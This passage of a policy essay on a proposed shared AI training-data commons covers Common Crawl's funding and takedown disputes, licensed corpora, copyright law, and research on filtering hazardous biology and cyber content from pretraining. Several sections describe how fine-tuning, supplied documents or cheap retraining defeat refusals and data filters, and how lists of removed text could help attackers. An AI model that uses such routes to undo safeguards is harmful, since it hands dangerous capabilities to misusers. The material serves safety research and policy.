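Sharing lists and filters could bring in the leading developers early, because they would give up little by joining. Text is harder to pool, as the history of Common Crawl shows.

### Common Crawl, the nearest existing thing

Technology entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl, an American non-profit, in 2007 to give outsiders the kind of web data that only large search companies had. According to its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, the archive holds more than 300 billion pages, and over 10,000 research papers cite it. Common Crawl samples the web about once a month. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.2 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, including 768 million addresses that the crawler had never visited.

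Hardly anyone used Common Crawl's archive to train language models in its first decade or so. The earliest model trained on it that is known to the researcher Dallas Card is Grover, from 2019. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with Common Crawl making up 60 per cent of its training mix. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 30 had used filtered versions of the archive. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that he had found its pages in the training data of thousands of models, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*.

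All this cost very little. Card calculates from tax filings that Elbaz gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and Microsoft gave $155,000. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023. The foundation spent only about $600,000 that year, according to *Commoncrawl Foundation*, Cause IQ's summary of its tax filings, which lists no employees. By 2024, revenue had reached $1.5 million and spending $1.3 million, according to Grantable, which also compiles tax filings.

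The foundation and publishers disagree about how much the foundation depends on AI companies. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its director, Rich Skrenta (2025), calls their donations "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, says more than 60 per cent of donated funds in 2024 came from donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers. The 2023 figures support the publishers' view, since the two companies' gifts equalled more than 80 per cent of the foundation's spending.

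Skrenta may be counting storage, which Amazon donates. *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile by the IIPC, an international association of web archives, puts the dataset at over nine petabytes. Storing that much at a typical commercial price of roughly two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $2 million a year. If storage counts as an operating need, OpenAI and Anthropic covered less than a fifth of the total. Either way, a founder who estimates the cost of a commons from the foundation's cash budget will badly underestimate it.

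### The dispute over removal

Reisner's article also accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers. The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove past Times articles, and that November a Times spokesman said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner found many of the articles still in the archive. He also found that the public search tool returned "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains whose pages were still in the archive.

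Skrenta replied that Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a standard web archiving format, and cannot edit them after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, the staff leave its pages out of later crawls and hide the old ones from the search tools. He wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how the index works and was never meant to confirm that the files were gone.

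The explanation is technically plausible but hard to reconcile with what the foundation had told publishers. In December 2024, its lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers and other rights holders, that the foundation had removed about half of the content in question. But Reisner found that the archive's content files showed no modifications since 2016.

The two sides also disagree about paywalls. Skrenta says the crawler never logs in or goes behind a paywall, while Reisner says it never runs the browser code that checks for a subscription. Both statements can be true, because some sites send every visitor the full article and rely on that code to hide it from nonsubscribers.

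The conflict has since grown. In April 2026 the Alliance demanded prompt removal on request and a ban on using the archive for AI. In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) reports that Digital Content Next, another trade body, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June. The group argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to ask.

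A new commons could avoid the technical part of this dispute by planning for deletion from the start. If it stored each publisher's pages separately, a removal would mean rewriting a few files and issuing a new version. It would still need a rule for copies already downloaded and for corpora that other people had derived from them. Common Crawl has no such control over its users, who agreed only to terms of use. Those terms also require users to cover its legal costs if their AI work leads to a claim. A free archive can ask for that, but members paying a subscription would probably expect the commons to cover theirs.

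### Openly licensed corpora against the open web

A corpus made only of text with clear permission would avoid much of this trouble, and two teams have built large ones. Langlais and colleagues built Common Corpus, which has two trillion tokens, covers many languages and includes a large amount of code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group whose 2020 corpus the Pile became a standard resource for open research, spent two years building a successor with its partners. *The Common Pile v0.1* introduced that successor in 2025. It contains eight terabytes of text, or about 2 to 2.7 trillion tokens at three to four bytes a token, before cleaning removes a good deal of it.

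The team spent much of the two years working out what rights holders had allowed. It took legal advice to decide which licences were open enough, since no widely used licence mentions AI. Software could identify licences reliably only for code. For everything else, the team relied on trusted sources and manual checks, partly to catch "laundered" licences, where somebody uploads a copyrighted work and labels it as free. Public-domain works were even harder to identify, because only a minority carried a machine-readable mark and some institutions mentioned the status only in the small print of a website. A commons could do this work once and share the results, which even a large developer might value.

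EleutherAI then tested how the restriction affects model performance. It trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, and found them comparable to leading models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. In a smaller test, it trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the Common Pile did better than the one trained on Common Corpus and about as well as the one trained on the original Pile, but worse than the one trained on FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl.

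EleutherAI ran this comparison and included its own dataset, and the English-language tests put the multilingual Common Corpus at a disadvantage. FineWeb's lead is more credible because it counts against EleutherAI. The group attributes that lead to FineWeb's larger starting pool, which let its makers keep only the best pages. If that is right, more open text would narrow the gap. But training on 28 billion tokens uses only about 1% of either licensed corpus, so the comparison measures text quality and doesn't show what happens when a large model needs more text than the corpus contains.

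| Corpus | Approximate size | Permission | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Out of copyright or openly licensed | Two small models comparable to others of their size |
| Common Pile v0.1 | 2–2.7 trillion tokens before cleaning | Out of copyright or openly licensed | 7-billion-parameter models comparable to peers with similar training budgets |
| FineWeb | At least 15 trillion tokens | Web pages, mostly without explicit permission | Better than the Common Pile in EleutherAI's small test |
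| Olmo 3 | 9.3 trillion in the pool, 5.9 trillion in the final mix | Mostly web pages without explicit permission | 32-billion-parameter model close to Qwen 3 of the same size |

Olmo 3 is the strongest evidence that open data can produce a good model. The Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But reasoning scores depend heavily on post-training, for which developers have no comparable shared resource, so pretraining data explains only part of the result. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

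### How far two trillion tokens would go

EleutherAI gives Qwen 3's training total as 36 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, another strong open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from 2025, and the table below adds JoyAI-LLM Flash from 2026. These totals count a document each time the model trains on it, and some of the text comes from other models, so they overstate how much distinct human writing each developer had. A fairer comparison is how many times a model would have to train on an open corpus to reach the same total.

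| Model | Training tokens | Readings of Common Corpus | Readings of the Olmo 3 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 20.7 trillion | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 18 | 3.9 |

Under the Olmo team's limit of repeating data about four to seven times, Common Corpus is too small for any of the three, while the Olmo pool is large enough for all of them. Adding the Common Pile to Common Corpus would help less than its size suggests, because the two licensed corpora overlap. Both draw on public-domain books, government documents and open code.

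A fully licensed corpus would currently supply only part of the text a large developer needs. A corpus built from the open web could supply enough, but it would have the same legal problems as Common Crawl. EleutherAI hopes to make up some of the shortage of licensed text with material from libraries. The Common Pile already contains almost 300,000 digitised books, many of them transcribed with old text-recognition software that modern tools could greatly improve on.

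### What the law allows

American courts have been fairly lenient toward developers that train on copyrighted text, but much less lenient about how they obtained it. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without consent, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown harm to their market, but warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted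 text is fair use remains open.

None of these cases settles the legal position of a commons, because the defendants copied text to train their own systems, whereas a commons would distribute copies for others to train on. Digital Content Next already accuses Common Crawl of distributing articles to companies that build competing products. At the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,000 a work, Common Crawl's entire 2024 revenue would cover only 500 books.

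In the European Union, a company may mine any text it can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, usually through a machine-readable notice. Research organisations and libraries may mine for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. A public research body could therefore collect more than a company could, though passing the text on to companies might forfeit the exception. In 2024 a Hamburg court interpreted the research exception broadly, applying it to LAION, a German non-profit, even though companies also used its image dataset. But LAION had published only links to the images, which is another argument for pooling lists of links.

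Personal data brings further duties. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private organisations that scrape the web for training or pay someone else to do it. These organisations usually claim a "legitimate interest", and must then show that they need the data and that the interests of the people in it don't outweigh their own. The Board suggests that they record when they collected each item and exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping. If several organisations take part, regulators would decide case by case which of them are responsible, so members of a commons could be held responsible for a crawl that they did not run.

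### A web that is closing

Many publishers are already restricting AI crawlers without waiting for the courts. Common Crawl's crawler is now among those that news sites block most often, as Tobitt reports, and the News/Media Alliance has entered more than 900 sites in its opt-out registry. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began letting sites charge AI crawlers for each page. However, PPC Land cites research in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23 per cent of their monthly visits, with no matching fall in how often AI systems cited them.

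As publishers block crawlers, old crawls become more valuable because nobody can collect those pages again, but they also contain the material that publishers most want removed. New crawls gradually lose professional journalism, which the richest developers can still buy. If this continues, a commons that relies on free crawling will fall further behind private corpora each year. A commons with the money and standing to negotiate with publishers could offer members content they would otherwise have to buy separately, and publishers might prefer a single customer that keeps records to dozens of crawlers that do not.

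### Who would pay

The most developed plans for public funding are European. *Europe's AI runs on web data it does not control* (Masanès, 2026) describes a declaration, Web Data for European Public AI, that asks governments to treat crawling, storing and indexing the web as public infrastructure, much as they treat satellite navigation. Six organisations agreed the text in Berlin on 6 October 2026, and eighteen more have signed since. The signatories include the consortium OpenEuroLLM, LAION, and Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus. Common Crawl is an observer. Neither Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, nor any leading American developer has signed. Signatories are not obliged to fund the infrastructure or use it.

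OpenWebSearch.EU's *Boosting digital sovereignty and competitiveness through a European Web Data Infrastructure* estimates that the service would cost about €50 million a year if it runs on Europe's existing public supercomputers, and about €200 million if Europe builds separate facilities. The lower figure is about 40 times what Common Crawl spends. It is also about 0.2 per cent of the €23 billion that an EU envoy wants to spend by 2028 on a European model close to the frontier, which would itself need large amounts of web data. Securing lasting funding is harder. *Remaining active* reports that the OpenWebSearch.EU project, which built an open web index with EU support, ended in April 2026, and that its former partners are now maintaining the index while they lobby for permanent funding. *Warum es mehr digitale Souveränität bei Webdaten braucht* (2026), a policy paper from the German political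 foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, also discusses who should finance and run such a service.

A levy on AI companies would provide steadier funding than grants. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, proposes that any company selling access to an AI model in the EU pay a percentage of its EU revenue into a single fund, wherever it trained the model. In return, owners of publicly available text could no longer opt out of training. Most of the money would go to creators through collecting societies, which already distribute music royalties. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Research would be exempt, and so would open-source models until somebody sold access to them.

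This would help a commons by ending the need to check millions of opt-outs before training. The share for "stewards" of public content could also pay for curation, if a training archive qualified as a steward. Mistral, which Open Future consulted, had itself called for a levy, so at least one developer seems willing to pay for legal certainty.

The proposal does not set the rate, though, and it exempts text behind paywalls, which owners could still license separately. A publisher that expected little from the fund would have a reason to put up a paywall. The public web could then shrink further, and only developers that could afford licenses would still be able to train on the best journalism.

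### A supplement to private data

The most likely failure is that developers add the commons' data to their own and keep their best data private. OpenAI and Anthropic already use Common Crawl this way, and neither publishes its cleaned version. Warning signs would be members contributing money but no text or filters, signing exclusive deals with publishers that the commons was trying to recruit, or declining to say what share of their training tokens came from the commons.

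The most useful figure to watch is the share of a member's training tokens that comes from the shared corpus. If that share were half, the corpus's curators would have a large influence on the model. If it were a tenth, the corpus might still be valuable to small developers and outside researchers, but even the most careful filtering would not affect the other nine tenths of the member's data.

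## Removing hazardous content from a shared corpus

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge stays in the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo the refusals with a little further training. Filtering hazardous text out of the corpus is a way to keep the model from learning it in the first place. A commons could do this once for all its members, provided that filtering works on large models and that the filtered text makes up most of their training data.

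### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of removing hazardous content from a training corpus. The project, by EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, aimed to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

They began by defining the hazard. To avoid handling truly dangerous material, they used a stand-in, a public set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio. Specialists had written the questions about subjects close to weapons work, choosing facts that are harmless in themselves, and had gathered 24,453 documents on the same subjects. This spared the team from deciding where acceptable biology ends, which a commons would have to do. (A commons might also want to remove text about AI misbehaviour, a separate question that comes up under contamination.)

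The next step was a search that took little compute. A language model listed telltale terms from those documents, and a program searched every document in the corpus for them. About 92 per cent contained too few of the terms to raise suspicion and stayed in without further checks.

A word search can't distinguish a history of vaccination from a laboratory manual, so the team also trained a classifier. This is a small language model that estimates how likely each flagged document is to be hazardous. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, some labelled by experts. Whoever runs the filter picks a threshold, and the filter removes documents that score above it. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the main model.

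Removing documents leaves a gap in the corpus, mostly in the sciences. In one version, the team filled it with text that the word search had flagged and the classifier had cleared. This text is harmless but close in topic to the hazardous material, so the model still learns ordinary biology. Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since said that adding general biology like this undoes most of the damage to the model's benign knowledge.

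Finally, someone has to compare a model trained on the filtered corpus with one trained on the original. An experiment at Anthropic shows why a curator shouldn't skip this expensive step. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate detector on a test set of documents written by a language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written rules to apply. It cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier and tried adding the large model as a second check.

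Models trained on the corpus that had been checked twice did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text, while filtering with the small classifier alone worked as intended. A commons that chose its filter by detection scores would have wrongly picked the double check. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which they had graded the detectors.

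### Counting the errors

Because hazardous text is rare, even an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless text. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.01 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus, or 1 billion tokens, is hazardous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of those tokens leaves 50 million behind. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless text, it removes about 100 billion harmless tokens, which make up more than 99 per cent of everything it removes.

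Running a second check on everything the first one flags means less harmless text is removed, but it lets more hazards through, because a document is now removed only if both checks flag it. For the table, we assume that the second check also catches 95 per cent of the hazards it sees and clears 99 per cent of the harmless text.

| | One check | Two checks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tokens left in | 50 million | 97.5 million |
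| Harmless tokens removed | About 100 billion | About 1 billion |

O'Brien and colleagues also kept more documents by adding a classifier, though the gain was smaller. For the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more scientific and instructional text, the word search alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents, and using the classifier as a second check reduced this to 4.96 per cent. For the main body of the corpus, they used only the word search and accepted the loss of 8.42 per cent of documents.

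A filter for dangerous biology will mostly make its mistakes on harmless biology, such as textbooks, medical advice and papers about treatments, so a loss of 1 per cent of harmless text overall could be a much larger share of the biology. A test of general knowledge would measure this damage poorly, so the curators should test knowledge of subjects closely related to the hazard.

### What filtered models know

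O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Always picking the longest answer on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version that never showed a model the options side by side, and on it the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

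The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of text. It used about 300 million tokens on the subjects the filter had targeted. The filtered models gained some of this knowledge but still had less of it than the unfiltered model. Their protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected only by post-training methods. When the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the post-training protection quickly failed, but the filtered models had no more of the hazardous knowledge than before.

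Anthropic's result was smaller. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering cut a model's accuracy on weapons questions by 33 per cent "relative" to chance. The raw scores were 33.7 per cent without filtering and 30.8 per cent with it, each uncertain by 0.4 points. Because every question has four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent, so only the part above 25 counts as knowledge:

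(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33 per cent

This is a fair way to present the result, but the unfiltered model had little knowledge for filtering to remove. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores varied across thresholds without a clear pattern.

Both experiments discarded whole documents, even though only one paragraph of a long article may be dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual words and phrases. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn anything dangerous enough to measure, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

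The researchers measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much training an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. When whole documents were removed, an ordinary model would need about a thirtieth of the training that the largest filtered model had received. When tokens were removed, it would need less than a seven-thousandth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than normal in biology and no worse in other subjects. Within the range of sizes tested, filtering had more effect on larger models.

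Rathi and Radford found that, after some refusal training, token-filtered models refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing more ordinary requests. This is surprising because one might expect a model that knows no medicine to have trouble recognising a medical question. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token labels also have a practical advantage for a commons, which could distribute them with the text and let members decide what to do with the marked passages.

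Filtering appears to remove facts more effectively than attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues note that two other teams removed toxic text from pretraining and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can pick up a tone or a willingness to comply from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A commons would therefore do better to start by removing hazardous technical knowledge than offensive language.

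### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Those experiments used small models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training corpus and from later practice tasks, but kept general coding. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

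On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, while a similar version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent. Filtering thus doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, K3, solved only 33.3 per cent, so the rest of the new training added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

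This is limited evidence about pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the company did not pretrain a new model on filtered text. The model presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about attacks.

Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. A programmer who can find and fix a flaw has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists cyber skills as an unsolved case for this reason, and raises the broader question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. A commons that promised its members safe models in every field would overstate what filters have achieved.

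### The dispute over relying on filters

The most important sceptic of filtering is Anthropic, which investigated using it against chemical and biological weapons and chose a different approach. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, explained why in 2026. He agreed that nobody can trick a model into revealing something it never learned, or get that knowledge by stealing the model, which is filtering's main attraction. But removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect, and broader filtering gave mixed results. To do better, Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that its models would be much less useful to scientists.

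Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research online. Anthropic prefers separate classifiers that detect dangerous exchanges while people use the model, because it can update the classifiers whenever someone finds a way around them.

O'Brien replied that Wei had left out the details needed to judge the result: how elaborate the filter was, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless biology, and whether the tests resembled exams or practical work. O'Brien's team had brought its models' WMDP-Bio scores close to chance without noticeably hurting their college-level biology. To avoid hindering scientists, he suggested that a developer could pretrain a model on filtered text, release it to the public, and train a second copy on the removed material for registered biologists.

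The two sides disagree partly about what happens as models grow. A sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from the general science it still has, in which case filtering would gradually stop working. So far, the trend has been the opposite. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that, among models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. But K3.1 Pro is about 600 times larger than the largest of those models and can reason through a problem at length, so we can't be confident that the trend extends to it.

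They are also talking about different products. Anthropic runs its models on its own computers and can monitor how people use them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't, so it can't use Wei's preferred alternative. For open-weight models, the alternatives to filtering are weaker and filtering has to accomplish more.

A user can still give a filtered model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, made their answers worse, and the two safeguards together worked better than either alone. But every defence failed when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

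In 2025 the team played this problem down, arguing that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. O'Brien has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had been thinking of chatbots, and that AI agents now help him enormously with programming although he already knows how to program. An attacker who has the documents could benefit in the same way. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, and worries that his paper was too optimistic. He still thinks that filtering prevents learning, but he wants developers to invest in models that resist both retraining and supplied text.

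The computing needed for retraining also costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. In their own test, on models that process proteins instead of words, removing viral proteins from pretraining made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models. Yet fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost ability for about $80, even in the largest model.

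O'Brien and colleagues anticipated the point about cost and argued that the main obstacle for an attacker is obtaining the text. Building the WMDP collections and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000, and assembling dangerous material would take more expertise. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who starts from nothing, but much weaker if somebody else has already collected the text.

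A newer technique uses the removed documents in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the stand-in for hazardous content. They filtered medical text out of the corpus, then after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step that adjusted the model to predict some of the removed text less well. They compared this with other safeguards by measuring how much medical text an attacker needed to make a model predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one.

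| Safeguard, on a model of about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 tokens |
| Token filtering | 230,000 tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression multiplied the number of tokens an attacker needed by 20, from 100,000 to 2 million, with little loss of general performance, and the advantage grew with model size. Still, 2 million tokens is only about 20 short novels. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mostly because the measures differ. A model can improve its predictions of medical prose by picking up vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested for particular facts. A commons that advertised how well its filter resists retraining would need to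 say whether it had measured text prediction or knowledge of particular facts.

Filtering hazardous text out of an open-weight model's training data mainly hinders people who lack that text or the skill to retrain the model on it. A closed model has other safeguards that can cover some of the filter's failures.

### What sharing would add

Large developers already filter their data, so the case for a shared filter depends on whether it would be better than theirs or reach developers that have none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one developer's filters, which cover duplicates, sexual content and personal data. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Filtering biological data requires specialists, and few small developers employ them. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios, for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*,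 that there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data is risky, so some developers make their best guess. A commons could pay for one group of experts to define the hazards, label examples and revise both as the science changes.

A commons could also let its members share the cost of testing filters, which is much greater than the cost of running them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments in pretraining curation as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. The *Deep Ignorance* filter ran for a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which would cost about $12,000 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. By a standard estimate of training cost, pretraining one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost around $75,000 at the same price. Comparing four filtering thresholds with an unfiltered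 model takes five such runs, or about $375,000, which twenty members could split for less than $19,000 each.

Common thresholds would make developers' filtering results comparable. Two developers can both say that they filter for biological hazards and mean different things. If they used the same filter at the same setting, a failure in one developer's model would be a warning to the other developer. A developer that filtered strictly would also have less reason to fear losing biology customers to a member that filtered less.

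All this applies only to text that passes through the filter. Suppose a member of the archive trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, half from the commons and half from unfiltered private data, and hazards were equally common in both halves before filtering. A filter that catches 95 per cent of hazardous tokens leaves 25 million in the shared half, but the private half still has 500 million, so the filter has removed less than half of the total. Members therefore need to run the filter on their private data too.

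### What sharing would cost

A list of removed documents would help anyone looking for hazardous text, and would give an attacker much of what O'Brien and colleagues thought would be hard to assemble. This problem gets worse as the filter improves. In the example above, less than 1 per cent of the text removed by a single check is hazardous, so an attacker would still have to do a lot of sorting. With two checks, nearly half of the removed text is hazardous.

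Keeping the list of removed documents secret may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution, but if a commons starts from a public crawl and publishes the filtered result, anyone can compare the two and see what is missing. An open corpus has little protection against this, whereas a members' archive could at least limit who sees the filtered version. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the filter has removed legitimate science. The commons could publish how much it removed from each subject and let a few vetted reviewers read samples.

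A single threshold also imposes one judgement on members with different needs. A company that serves hospitals needs virology text that the maker of a children's tutor could do without. The same filtering tools can also remove ideas that a government dislikes. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point to a "mainstream values corpus" that the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper developed for training local models. They also cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, even though the developers had not chosen to censor anything. This apparently happened because state censorship had shaped the Chinese text available for training.

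A shared corpus would give whoever controls its filter a similar reach over every member's model. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and their examples don't show that a filter for pathogen research leads to political censorship. They do give a commons good reason to define hazards narrowly and publish the definitions, even if it keeps the removed documents private. (Who should vote on the thresholds is a question for the rules on governance.)

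Developers outside the commons would go on using the unfiltered web. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own test, an open model from the rival Chinese developer DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent, above the filtered K3.1 Pro and below the unfiltered version. By that measure, Moonshot did avoid raising the level of hacking ability available in open models, but an attacker could still download DeepSeek's model, which is better at hacking than the filtered K3.1 Pro. Even if most open-weight developers shared a filter, the public would still have access to whatever the most capable non-member released.

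### Tiered access to the removed text

Deleting hazardous text for everyone would hurt the researchers who need it most, so a commons might keep it and control who can train on it. Roland and colleagues have a method that would let one model serve both these researchers and the public. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and send most of what the model learns from virology papers, for example, into the virology module. The developer can then switch that module off for the public and on for approved users.

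Roland and colleagues tested removable modules on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. With a module switched off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered text. Supporting five combinations of subjects took one training run instead of five. The method also worked better than filtering when only some of the sensitive documents were labelled. A commons could support it by labelling documents by subject and leaving the rest to members. However, an open-weight developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before release, and the team tested resistance to retraining only against an attacker who had about half a million tokens to train on.

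Access rules also need an agreed hazard scale. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
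| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect people | Approved uses in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants in which such traits exceed those of known natural strains | Users screened in advance, in a secure research environment |

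In a secure research environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that staff have checked. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside. This would avoid UK Biobank's problem with downloaded copies, but the environment would need enough secure computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund such a platform and create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Researchers would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal to a neutral body.

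The levels would need adapting for a text commons. They mainly cover laboratory data such as genetic sequences and measurements, whereas language models are trained on papers that describe such results in prose. They also apply only to new data, while much of a pretraining corpus has been public for years. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scale rests on the assumption that models learn to predict a trait from data about that trait. Yet some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone, which belong at a lower level. If this ability becomes common, the scale will need revising.

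The most practical objection is that restricting access to hazardous data could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, points out that much early research on the virus would probably have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists published the first genome on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters cells, and vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

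Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The blog post praises the rest of the proposal but objects that in January 2020 nobody knew how large the outbreak would become. A decision would have been needed while the evidence was still thin, perhaps before a panel had met, and a delay of a few weeks could have slowed vaccines and tests. The exception would have to take effect quickly, without waiting for a committee. The data could open automatically when health authorities report a new human outbreak, and the board could restore restrictions later. That would sometimes release data about a virus that turned out to be a minor threat, and nobody could take the copies back.

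A pretraining commons would not need to add new papers as quickly as a laboratory database does. Pretraining takes months, so a paper added to the corpus in January would not help a model until much later. Researchers who needed it sooner would give it directly to a model they already had. Models trained on filtered data can still use text supplied this way, which is a weakness when the user is an attacker but would be valuable in an outbreak. The commons could keep recent pathogen research out of the general corpus and still let approved laboratories use their models to search it from the first day.

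## Recording where the data came from and checking what a model was trained on

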